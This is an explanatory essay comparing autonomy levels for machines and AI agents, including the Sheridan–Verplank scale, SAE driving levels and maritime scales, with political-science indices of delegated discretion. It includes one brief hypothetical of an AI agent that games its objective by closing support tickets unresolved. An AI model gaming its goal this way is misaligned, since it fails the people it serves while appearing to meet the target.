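# Measuring the authority given to AI agents: autonomy levels and political-science discretion indices

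## Delegated authority and the two ways of scoring it

Delegation means one party giving authority to another. Legislatures delegate when they tell a government agency to write the detailed rules on air pollution, and companies and private users now delegate a good deal to software. Two fields have developed ways to measure how much authority is delegated. Engineers sort machines into numbered levels of automation or autonomy, and researchers have recently proposed such levels for AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using tools that act on the world. Political scientists count the powers and restrictions in the text of laws and compute an index of how much freedom an agency has. Both methods produce a number, but it is far from clear that the two numbers measure the same thing.

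American law contains both wide and narrow grants of authority. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must decide whether granting an application for a radio station license would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". The statutory sentence that sets this test contains no figure or checklist. In the U.S. Code's *Minimum wage* section, Congress set the wage itself at $7.25 an hour, reached in three dated steps, so the officials who enforce it have no say over the amount.

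Suppose a company's accounts department uses two AI agents. One reads invoices and drafts payments, which a clerk checks and sends. The other reads the same invoices and sends the money itself. Both may run on the same model and read invoices equally well. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) make the same distinction with email in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They want stricter controls on sending than on drafting, because a user can throw away a draft but can't recall a sent message.

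The contrast within each pair is less sharp than it looks. Congress also made the FCC wait thirty days after public notice before granting a broadcasting license, and it let interested parties petition against the application. A few lines below the $7.25 minimum wage, it gave an administrator the power to set piece rates for people working from home in Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands. The agent that sends money probably has limits too. One published protocol for purchases by AI agents, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), links a checkout mandate for what the agent buys to a payment mandate for the money. Somewhat like a statute, the payment mandate grants a power and can restrict it. According to a summary by the vendor Eco, when the user won't be present, the user signs both mandates in advance, and the payment mandate can set a budget, allowed payees, and ranges of amounts and dates.

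### Principals, delegates and what passes between them

The principal is whoever holds authority, such as a legislature, a company or a user, and hands part of it to a delegate. Economists and political scientists usually call the delegate the "agent", a usage that goes back at least to Jensen and Meckling, who in 1976 defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one party performs a service for another and receives some decision authority to do it. "Delegate" avoids confusion with "AI agent" and covers both agencies and machines.

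*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Jensen and Meckling's definition to AI agents and divides the scope of the delegation into data access, inference rights, tool rights and action rights. It explains that a principal would want to restrict an AI agent, even though the agent has no career or bank account of its own, because nobody can write down an objective completely. An agent told to resolve support tickets quickly, for example, may close them unresolved. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) adds a corrector (the clerk in the accounts department), who observes the delegate's outputs and fixes some of them.

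A constraint is any restriction that the principal attaches to a power, such as a spending cap, an expiry date, or a duty to get approval first. Discretion is the room for choice that remains under those restrictions. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) treat it as a continuum in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*. If Congress had limited airborne benzene to one part per million, they point out, the Secretary of Labor would have had little choice but to enforce that limit. A law that lets an agency set farm price supports anywhere between 60 and 90 percent of a benchmark leaves the agency some choice. Epstein and O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999) gives examples of real laws near the two ends of the continuum. Congress fixed the Social Security increase of 1973 at exactly 11 percent, while the 1970 Clean Air Act required the "best available control technology" and left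 the Environmental Protection Agency to decide what "best" meant.

A numerical limit can restrict a delegate less than a vague phrase does. In *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers' Research et al* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected the challengers' argument that when Congress lets an agency raise money, it must set a numerical limit. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, described a hypothetical law under which the FCC could demand any sum up to $5 trillion. The program in question costs a tiny fraction of that, so the cap would restrict nothing. The phrase "public interest" is less open than it sounds, because courts read it in light of the purposes and requirements of the statute around it. Anyone who measures discretion by counting restrictions therefore has to decide how to treat the ones that don't bind.

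Autonomy is different from discretion. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which developers have designed an AI agent to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that developers can make this design decision separately from the system's capability, which is what it is able to do whether or not anyone allows it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Their definition is a little closer to capability because it refers to a "capacity". Feng and colleagues' definition is more useful here because the subject is the authority people have given to agents.

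On that version, a very capable system can have almost no authority. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that does well on benchmarks but must consult its user before every action. They also describe a less capable agent with high autonomy, whose only tool is a calculator and which runs in the background all day, doing large numbers of sums unsupervised. This second agent decides almost nothing, which suggests that an agent can have high autonomy without much authority.

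### Levels and coded indices

Scoring by level puts a whole case into one of a short, ordered series of categories. A rater compares the system with a written description of each category and picks the closest. At one of the six levels that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose, for instance, the system does most tasks independently but relies on its principal for "critical determinations". To place the invoice agent, a rater would have to decide whether the clerk's approval of a payment is a critical determination or a routine click. The resulting score is short and easy to remember, but it omits any feature that the descriptions don't mention. An agent that may spend $50 without asking could easily be given the same level as one that may spend $5 million.

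In a coded index, people or software mark features of a document as present or absent under written rules. The features might include whether a provision gives the agency something to decide, whether the law requires public hearings, and whether the power expires. A formula then combines the marks. Epstein and O'Halloran did this for 257 important American laws with a list of fourteen types of restriction. Their formula takes the share of a law's provisions that delegate power and reduces it according to how many of those types the law contains. The method is designed so that no coder has to judge directly how much authority a document grants. That judgment is built into the formula's weights instead. If every provision counts as one, a very important provision counts as much as one that barely matters.

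### What kind of number comes out

Measurement theory distinguishes four types of scale by how much information their numbers carry. A nominal scale uses numbers only as names, as with bus routes, so a higher number doesn't mean more of anything. An ordinal scale gives an order but no distances. The runner who finishes second in a race, for example, may have lost by a second or by a minute. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. In Celsius, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale adds a true zero, as with weight, so a ten-kilogram bag is twice as heavy as a five-kilogram one.

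Autonomy levels are ordinal, so they rank level 4 above level 2 but don't measure the distance between them. The discretion index looks like a ratio scale, because it runs from 0 to 1 and a law that delegates nothing scores 0. But an agency that scores 0.4 may not have twice the freedom of one that scores 0.2, even though the score calculated from the coders' marks is twice as high.

Whatever its scale, an instrument also has to be reliable, meaning that it gives the same result when different people use it on the same case or when one person uses it twice. For instruments that depend on human judgment, researchers usually check inter-rater agreement, and raw percentages flatter them. Suppose two coders each read the same hundred provisions, each marks twenty as delegating power, and they give the same answer on 84. That sounds good. But two people who picked twenty provisions each at random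 would already agree on about 68, simply because both would say "no" to most of the list. The statistic called kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (84 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Weighted kappa, used for ordered levels, treats a disagreement between levels 2 and 3 as milder than one between levels 1 and 5.

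Validity is harder to achieve than reliability. A measure is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and two coders can agree on every mark while their index captures something other than discretion. One simple check is to look at the extremes. The 25 laws in Epstein and O'Halloran's sample that delegated nothing included the admission of Alaska as a state, the creation of the Martin Luther King holiday, and a number of tax acts, which fits Congress's tradition of keeping control of tax policy. This is somewhat reassuring, but an index can score the obvious zeros correctly and still misjudge the laws in the middle of the range, where most laws fall.

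### What a measure should register

To judge whether a measure of authority is valid, we must first say what authority consists of. There are at least five candidates for what a measure of an AI agent's authority should capture, and they serve as tests for each instrument.

- Which decisions the delegate may make. Permission to choose the date of a payment is a different thing from permission to choose who gets paid, and a measure that can't tell them apart is missing something basic. The same goes for drafting and sending.
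- How many decisions. An AI agent that can approve refunds has less authority than one that can approve refunds, change prices and sign up suppliers, if everything else is equal.
- Under what restrictions. These include caps, lists of permitted payees and required approvals, as well as the presence of a corrector who can step in. Ideally a measure would also notice when a restriction is idle, like the $5 trillion cap.
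- With what stakes. In 1988, as Epstein and O'Halloran recount, Congress set up a twelve-member commission with essentially one power, to draw up a list of military bases to close. Once the secretary of defense had accepted the list as a whole, it took effect unless Congress voted it down. The commission recommended closing 86 bases and realigning another 54. A simple count of its powers would have made it look trivial. For AI, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep this consideration apart from autonomy, under the name "efficacy", and contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. Tomašev and colleagues would add reversibility, since a mistake that the principal can undo costs less.
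- For how long. A payment mandate that expires tonight hands over less than a standing permission with the same budget per purchase. Legislators know this device well: half of the laws in Epstein and O'Halloran's sample put a time limit on some delegated power.

The list omits two plausible items, the delegate's capability and whether it does what its principal wanted. If a company replaces the model behind its invoice agent with a much better one but keeps the same clerk and permissions, it has given the agent no more authority on paper, although the clerk may start checking the drafts less carefully. The AI agent that closes support tickets unresolved has used its authority badly, and its owner might well want to take some of it back, but the bad behavior doesn't change how much the agent was free to decide.

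## The Sheridan–Verplank levels of automation and their revisions

Many of the numbered scales of automation that engineers use descend from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report from the Man-Machine Systems Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The report reviews how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, including the vehicles' sensors and mechanical arms. It covers topics from control hardware to programming languages and models of human performance.

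A teleoperator is a machine that lets a person work in a place too remote or dangerous to enter. By the late 1970s divers were near the limit of the depths at which they could work safely, and no one knew how to build a robot that could do varied underwater jobs alone. The MIT researchers favored a compromise called supervisory control, in which a computer runs the machine for short periods while a person plans the work, watches, and steps in when necessary. For example, an operator could choose a nut and program an arm under development in the lab to take it off its bolt. The computer turned the nut, pulled, and determined from the resistance whether it was off, repeating these steps until it was.

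Neither "manual" nor "automatic" describes that arrangement well. Sheridan and Verplank's scale fills in the space between the two.

### Ten levels for one decision

The table paraphrases the wording that later writers usually reproduce, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000.

| Level | What the computer does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
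| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few options | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Follows the advice or ignores it |
| 5 | Picks an option and carries it out if the human approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Picks an option, waits a limited time, then acts | Can veto the action before the time runs out |
| 7 | Picks an option and acts, then always reports | Finds out afterwards |
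| 8 | Picks an option and acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Picks an option and acts, and reports if it decides to | Finds out only what the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | Nothing |

The scale breaks a decision into steps: finding the options, choosing one, approving the choice, acting on it, and informing the human. At higher levels, the computer takes over more of these steps, and near the top it also controls what the human is told.

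Suppose an unmanned submersible is inspecting a pipeline, with an operator on a ship above, and its sonar detects a fishing net ahead. The submersible could go over the net, go around it, or turn back.

- At level 3, the computer shows the operator two options, over and around, and the operator picks one. The human has the final say, but the computer already has some influence, because the operator may never think of turning back.
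- At level 5, the computer picks the route over the net and asks for approval. If the operator has gone to get coffee, the vehicle waits.
- At level 6, the computer picks the same route and announces that it will start in twenty seconds. If the operator is away, the vehicle goes.
- At level 7, the vehicle goes over the net immediately and then reports. The operator can't stop this crossing but can change the instructions before the next one.
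- At level 10, the vehicle goes over the net, and the operator may never learn that there was one.

These steps change different things. Moving from level 3 to level 5 gives the computer the choice of route, subject to the operator's consent. At level 6 the computer still chooses, but it goes ahead with the crossing if the operator doesn't respond, instead of waiting for consent. At level 7 the operator can no longer veto the decision. From there up to level 10, the computer decides about the net in every case, and the levels differ in how much the operator finds out.

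The difference in control between one level and the next can also depend on details that the levels don't specify, such as how long the operator has to veto an action at level 6. An operator with two hours to veto a route has nearly as much control as one who must approve it, but an operator with half a second has hardly more control than at level 7.

Later versions of the scale divide the levels differently. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, a page in an oil-industry reference work, gives a revised scale with eight levels instead of ten. At the top level, the computer does everything autonomously, with no finer distinctions about reporting. At the lowest level, the human does everything except the physical operation, which the machine performs. An autopilot holding a heading set by the pilot would fit there. It has no obvious place in the ten-level table, because the human takes every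 action at level 1 and the computer is already choosing by level 5.

### From one number to a profile of four

The autopilot is awkward to place because a single scale mixes up deciding and doing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with this in their 2000 revision by separating four functions, which PetroWiki summarizes:

1. Information acquisition is sensing and recording data.
2. Information analysis is drawing inferences from the data.
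3. Decision and action selection is choosing among the alternatives.
4. Action implementation is carrying out the choice.

Each function gets its own level, so a system has a profile of four levels. In a hospital, software might flag abnormal readings and combine them into a diagnosis without help, a doctor might choose the drug, and an automatic pump might deliver it. This system is highly automated in acquisition, analysis and implementation, but hardly at all in decision. A rater using the original scale would have to pick one number for the whole system, and would probably either hide the doctor's role or ignore most of the automation.

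The profile costs something, because two profiles don't always have an order. If one system is at least as automated as another in all four functions, and more automated in one of them, it is clearly the more automated of the two. But compare these two hospital systems, with each function scored from 1 to 10:

| | Acquisition | Analysis | Decision | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
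| System B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

System A diagnoses by itself and leaves treatment to the doctor. System B relies on the doctor's diagnosis, then chooses a dose and gives it. We can't say which is "more automated" without deciding how many levels of automation in analysis equal one level in decision-making, and ordinal scales don't provide that ratio. But there is a strong case that System B has more authority over the patient, because it decides what dose the patient receives.

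### What happens when the automation fails

Researchers developed these scales mainly to learn how automation affects the people who work with it. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a control task into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. Their levels of automation assigned these jobs to the human, the computer or both in different combinations. Thirty people performed the task in a simulation in which the automation failed several times.

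People performed best when the computer implemented the actions, as long as it was working normally. When it failed, people recovered less well if it had been doing the implementation. Automating the selection of options reduced workload and improved situation awareness (the operator's knowledge of what is going on), but it improved performance only slightly. The oddest result was that human and computer were worse at generating options together than either was alone. On a single scale of automation, sharing a job falls between doing it by hand and automating it, so one would expect performance to fall in between too. An experiment with thirty participants can't settle much, but this one suggests that which jobs the computer takes matters at least as much as how many.

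In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared two or more degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment, counting a system as more automated if it automated a function to a higher level, automated a later function, or automated more functions. This method couldn't have ordered a pair like the two hospital systems above, but none of the experiments compared such a pair. The researchers then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the ranking by automation matched the ranking by results. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

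| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the human takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and worse recovery from failure. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Workload fell with more automation, but the drop was not statistically significant, and two of the twelve experiments found a strong increase.

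The trade-off was much sharper in the six experiments where automation crossed from analyzing information to selecting actions. In these, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, although only two of the six seem to have tested the latter. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people lose awareness of the situation when they only watch instead of choosing actions themselves. If they're right, the line between informing a decision and making it matters more than the other lines on the scale.

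These results may not apply to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two of those four tested people on tasks close to their own work, one with airline pilots and the other with air traffic controllers. The pilots' routine performance improved with more automation, while the controllers showed no effect on any of the six outcomes in the meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran an experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. Automation had no detectable effect on the operators' routine performance or workload. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, whereas in the meta-analysis it fell on average.

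That is a serious gap in the evidence, but it doesn't refute the lumberjack effect. Under the ranking method, a tau of 0 means that an experiment found no statistically significant difference, and small experiments often miss real ones. Apart from the air traffic controllers, Jamieson and Skraaning's table also had no results for professionals taking over after a failure, so what happens to experts in that situation remains mostly unknown.

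### Whether levels help designers

In 2012, before the meta-analysis, the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. It argued that levels focus attention on the machine, when what matters is how well the machine and its operators work together.

The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on the question in 2017 and 2018. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes the issue's purpose as closing a gap between research and what designers need. David Kaber, who had run the 1999 experiment with Endsley, wrote the opening paper. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he conceded that individual experiments conflict and that the models' predictions often fail to match how people behave in real workplaces.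 But he still found levels "handy", and argued that researchers should be reluctant to discard them without a better alternative. He wanted more detailed levels, with better descriptions of how people respond to each, and cited the car industry's adoption of driving levels as a sign that the idea was useful.

Jamieson and Skraaning thought that adding detail to the levels would be wasted effort because the concept was faulty. Their best evidence comes from companies that had tried levels and given up on them. According to a Federal Aviation Administration working group, several airlines started with rigid definitions of levels for their pilots but dropped them after concluding that the definitions assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". A pilot can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system in different combinations, many of which can't be ranked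 as higher or lower than one another. In oil drilling, a group working on automation discussed the levels over five or six meetings. A chief software architect at the drilling company Schlumberger asked a workshop in 2014 whether anyone found the concept useful, and nobody said yes.

Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich made a different objection in the same debate. They argued that designers should start from interdependence, the ways in which human and machine rely on each other during a task. Assigning a level treats the work as something to divide between them, but each still needs to see, predict and influence what the other is doing. Two submersibles could both run at level 6 with the same twenty-second veto, but if one operator gets a video feed and the other gets just a line of text, only the first can judge the route.

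Others were more sympathetic to levels. Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could answer some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Endsley stated her view in the title of her contribution, *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design*. Her broader model is compatible with much of the criticism, since her slides *Situation awareness and the future of automation* treat the level of autonomy as one choice among several, along with which functions to automate and when.

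The two sides are partly defending different claims. Levels have been poor predictors of how experts perform in a cockpit or a control room, and the airlines' experience is hard to dismiss. Endsley's more modest claim, that designers have to decide how much a machine does without a human, remains true even if the predictions fail. Sheridan said in 2018 that he had never meant the levels as "a prescription for designing automation" (reported in Canellas and Haga, 2020).

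### Levels as a measure of authority

Much of this dispute matters less if the aim is to measure authority. A principal who wants to know how much authority it has handed over needs an accurate description of who decides, not a forecast of the operator's workload. The ten levels still help with this, particularly in the middle of the scale.

Shipping organizations have adapted the levels for this purpose. An appendix to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reproduces a table from Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships. One column shows who has the authority to make decisions, and another shows who initiates the action. The other two cover acquiring and analyzing information, so the table closely follows the four-function model.

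| Degree of automation | Authority to decide | Action initiated by | Human's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0, human operated | Human | Human | Controls everything |
| A1, human directed | Human | Human | Decides and acts on the system's suggestions |
| A2, human delegated | Human | System | Must confirm decisions and can reject them |
| A3, human supervised | System | System | Always receives a report |
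| A4, full automation | System | System | Receives a report only in an emergency |

At A2 the system starts the action, but the human keeps authority because nothing goes ahead without confirmation. At A3 the system no longer waits for confirmation, and authority passes to it. The top two degrees have the same entries for authority and initiation, and differ only in reporting. Levels 7 to 10 on the older scale also differ mainly in reporting. Reporting still matters because the principal can't correct or withdraw a power without knowing how the delegate uses it, but it provides oversight of decisions the machine has already made.

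A timed veto is harder to classify, and the Bureau Veritas table has no clear place for a system that waits twenty seconds and then goes ahead unless the operator objects. A British industry code in the same appendix describes decisions under a timed veto as shared between the operator and the vessel. The American Bureau of Shipping, another certifier, sorts Sheridan's ten levels into four groups. It puts systems that need approval under "smart" decision support and systems with a timed veto under "semi-autonomy". It also puts level 7 under "semi-autonomy", which is questionable for a measure of authority because the operator at that level has no veto.

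The scale covers only one of the five things that a measure of authority should capture, restrictions, and only those restrictions that involve a human approving, vetoing or being informed. For example, a submersible that may cross a fishing net without asking and one that may cut a seabed cable without asking could both be at level 7, even though the second could black out an island.

Rating each decision separately can fix some of this. Under the British code, the level of control may differ between functions aboard the same vessel, and the International Maritime Organization, the UN body for shipping, allows a ship to operate at more than one degree of autonomy during a single voyage. A submersible might then get level 7 for avoiding obstacles and level 5 for cutting anything. These ratings would give a principal far more information than one number for the whole vehicle, but they would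 be a list of permissions with levels attached, and someone would still have to decide which entries matter most.

Even a complete list of levels would need to record who can change the system's level. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a thesis from North Carolina State University, uses the term "invocation authority" for control over when a system shifts work between human and computer. Either the human or the computer can hold this authority, or they can share it by proposing changes for each other's approval. A submersible at level 5 has much more authority than that level suggests if it can move itself to level 7 whenever the operator is slow to answer.

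The research on failures also affects how much weight to give a veto. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less its operators know about what is happening and the less likely they are to be able to take over. An operator who has watched the submersible cross two hundred nets safely may not look up for the next one. The vehicle is still at level 6 and the operator still has twenty seconds to stop it, but the operator is less likely to use that time to catch a mistake than on the first day.

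## The SAE levels of driving automation

The best-known levels of automation for cars come from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, which first issued them in January 2014. They describe which parts of the whole job of driving the machine does, whereas Sheridan's ten levels describe how far a computer takes part in a single decision, such as whether to cross a fishing net. Several writers on AI agents have since borrowed the SAE format.

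As of 2026, the latest edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, usually called J3016, is from 2021. A successor to the equivalent international standard, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, has been in preparation since August 2023.

### How a feature gets its level

J3016 assigns levels to individual features, such as adaptive cruise control or automated parking. A feature's level depends mainly on how it and the human share the dynamic driving task. That task covers everything a driver does in real time to get a vehicle through traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens on it, planning maneuvers and signaling. It excludes choosing a destination and deciding when to leave.

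The fallback is the response when something breaks down or the feature reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle. Either a human or the system must then keep driving or bring the vehicle to a safe stop. These conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD) and can include types of road, places, speeds, weather and times of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

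The level then follows from a short series of questions.

1. Does the feature steer or control speed on a sustained basis? If it does neither, it is Level 0. If it does only one of them, it is Level 1.
2. If it does both, does it also do all the watching and responding? If not, it is Level 2.
3. If so, who performs the fallback? If the feature relies on a human for this, even occasionally, it is Level 3.
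4. If the feature always performs its own fallback, does its ODD have limits? If so, it is Level 4, and if not, Level 5.

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
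| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Human, on request | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Suppose a car is crawling along a freeway in heavy traffic when a mattress falls off the truck in front. With a Level 2 feature on, the car may be steering and braking by itself, but the driver has to watch the road and react if the car doesn't. With a Level 3 feature on, the system has to react to the mattress. If police further on are sending all traffic down an exit ramp, the system prompts the driver to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds after the prompt. At Level 4 the driver can be asleep, because the car will stop safely by itself if nobody takes over. A Level 5 feature would do the same on any road and in any weather that a typical human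 driver could manage.

At Level 3, people don't have to watch the road, but they must notice a request to take over and respond to it. SAE compares noticing the request to hearing a telephone ring without having listened for it. Endsley's automation conundrum suggests that responding is hard for someone who hasn't been watching the road.

The level also affects when the human can take back control. Features at Levels 1 to 3 switch off as soon as the user asks. At Levels 4 and 5, the system may delay the handover for a few seconds, for instance until it has finished a tight curve or moved the car out of a closely spaced convoy.

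Level 0 includes automatic emergency braking, because that system acts only for a moment and J3016 covers only sustained driving. A car that can brake hard without the driver's input therefore gets the same level as one that can't, even though few driving decisions have higher stakes.

### What the numbers mean

Manufacturers assign a feature's level based on what they designed it to do, not on a measurement. SAE International explains that no complete set of tests could verify a level. Poor performance doesn't automatically change the level. A feature designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 even if it encounters a road it can't handle. Similarly, a Level 3 user who falls asleep still officially has the role of being ready to take over.

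An SAE level is based on the roles the manufacturer intends for the driver and the system, which is closer to a measure of authority than a performance test would be. But the manufacturer's intentions may differ from what the principal allows. SAE gives the example of a prototype designed for Level 4 that is still on trial, with a test driver supervising it and ready to intervene. J3016 classes this car as Level 4, the same as a finished version with nobody at the wheel, although the company testing it has given it much less authority.

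SAE also describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", which literally means that they are only names. SAE uses the phrase more narrowly, to mean that a higher level doesn't imply a better feature, more sophisticated technology or a later launch. This narrower claim is true, since airport people movers on enclosed tracks are Level 4 and have existed for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

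But the levels are ordinal as a description of who does the driving. From Level 1 to Level 4, the system keeps the jobs it had at the level below and takes on another, and at Level 5 it loses its limits on where and when it can drive. SAE lists "a step-wise progression through the levels" among its changes to an earlier German scale, so it is understandable that people read the levels as ordered. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, observe that people also treat higher levels as more advanced or more desirable, and suggest that future schemes might drop the numbers.

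J3016 also rules out fractional and qualified levels, since a "2.5" would make it unclear who is responsible for watching the road. Some manufacturers still advertise "L2+" systems, and McNamara (2026), in *2027 will be the UK’s year of the self-driving car*, writes of a European "L2++" market. Drivers have to supervise these systems just like any other Level 2 system.

A level applies to a feature, so a single car can have several levels. One of SAE's examples is a car with Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 assistance on highways, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. The car's level at any moment is that of the feature in use, so a car described as "Level 4" could be one whose only Level 4 feature is parking.

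### A shuttle and a robotaxi

Two hypothetical services fit SAE's definitions. One is a driverless shuttle that runs along one street between a train station and a hospital. The other is a robotaxi that takes passengers anywhere in a large city.

| | Shuttle | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | System | System |
| Watching and responding | System | System |
| Fallback | System | System |
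| ODD | Limited: one street, daylight, up to 15 mph | Limited: every street in the city, day and night, most weather |
| Level | 4 | 4 |

The shuttle and the robotaxi differ only in the conditions they are limited to. The shuttle decides when to brake for a pedestrian and how long to wait behind a parked van. The robotaxi makes these decisions too, but it must also change lanes, turn across oncoming traffic, merge onto fast roads and find places to stop. It makes more kinds of decisions, makes them far more often, and can do more harm because it travels faster. A measure of authority should rate the robotaxi much higher, but both vehicles have the same SAE level.

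Even the order of the levels can mislead. A Level 3 feature that drives on every freeway in a country handles more situations than the shuttle, and at much higher speeds, but ranks one level lower because a human must be ready to take over.

SAE treats the human's role and the conditions of use as separate dimensions, but admits that J3016 "collapses these two axes" into one set of levels for simplicity. An accurate description of a feature therefore needs both its level and its operational design domain (ODD), a pair that SAE calls a usage specification. Kim and colleagues propose splitting the scale in two, with one scale for human responsibilities and another for the system's capabilities and ODD. Their evidence comes partly from a three-hour workshop with seven European experts, which is thin, but the case for splitting the scale follows directly from the standard's definitions.

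The operational design domain (ODD) is more informative than the level as a measure of authority. It lists restrictions on place, speed, time and weather, similar to the conditions a legislature attaches to an agency's powers. But it is an imperfect record of permission because it mostly describes what the technology can handle. SAE would still give Level 5 to a vehicle that could drive anywhere but had to stay inside the United States for legal or business reasons, even though that restriction limits the vehicle's authority.

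The usage specification also omits where the vehicle goes and when. In a robotaxi fleet, software may plan the routes and choose the destinations to serve purposes the operator has set. J3016 leaves these choices out of the dynamic driving task, so a robotaxi has the same level whether a human dispatcher assigns every trip or an algorithm decides which neighborhoods get a car.

Remote human help can be just as hard to see. If a Level 4 vehicle stops for an object in its lane, a remote assistant may look through the vehicle's cameras, recognize an empty bag and tell the vehicle to drive over it. The vehicle remains Level 4 because it still does the driving. If it depended on a remote human to perform the fallback, it would be Level 3.

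### Responsibility and the law

The most important legal boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. According to SAE International's one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), "you are driving" when a Level 1 or 2 feature is on, even with your feet off the pedals, but you are not driving when a feature at Level 3 or above is on, even if you are sitting in the driver's seat. The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* offers a similar test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

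J3016 doesn't establish that liability passes from the human to the manufacturer at Level 3. SAE calls the levels "technical rather than legal" and warns that words such as "driver" may mean something different in law. Still, SAE largely adopted the scale from a 2013 legal study by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, and added Level 5. Some American states have defined "autonomous" in law to mean roughly Level 3 and above, and the US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported.

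Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a pass-or-fail self-driving test instead of levels. To pass, a vehicle must be designed or adapted so that a feature lets it travel autonomously, meaning that no person controls it or monitors it in order to intervene immediately. It must also be capable of doing this "safely and legally", a phrase the UK government's *Automated Vehicles* quotes from the Act. The first requirement resembles SAE's line between Levels 2 and 3. For the second, the government rather than the manufacturer judges whether the feature works, which J3016 does not cover.

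The Act also creates a new legal role, the user-in-charge, for a person who sits where they could take control while the car drives itself. If the car runs a red light, the user-in-charge has committed no offence, and a government-authorized company is responsible for how the car drives. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as insuring the car, and must take over when the car issues a "transition demand". A user-in-charge who ignores the demand loses the protection once the time allowed has run out. An injured person usually claims from the vehicle's insurer, who can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

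The roles in British law don't match SAE's. When a Level 4 feature that drives only on motorways is on, SAE treats the person behind the wheel as a passenger. According to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, a vehicle needs no user-in-charge under British law only if it can drive itself for the whole journey. A vehicle with a motorway-only feature can't, so the same person would be a user-in-charge, with legal duties that no passenger has. If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to keep it roadworthy and deal with breakdowns.

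The Act also involves the older kind of delegation, to a minister. A 2018 law let the minister list vehicles as automated at their own discretion, and Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) point out that the list was still empty in June 2026. The 2024 Act limits that power by requiring the minister to issue a statement of safety principles and use it to decide which vehicles to authorize. Parliament has thus limited the minister's discretion over how much authority to give the car, which is also a delegate.

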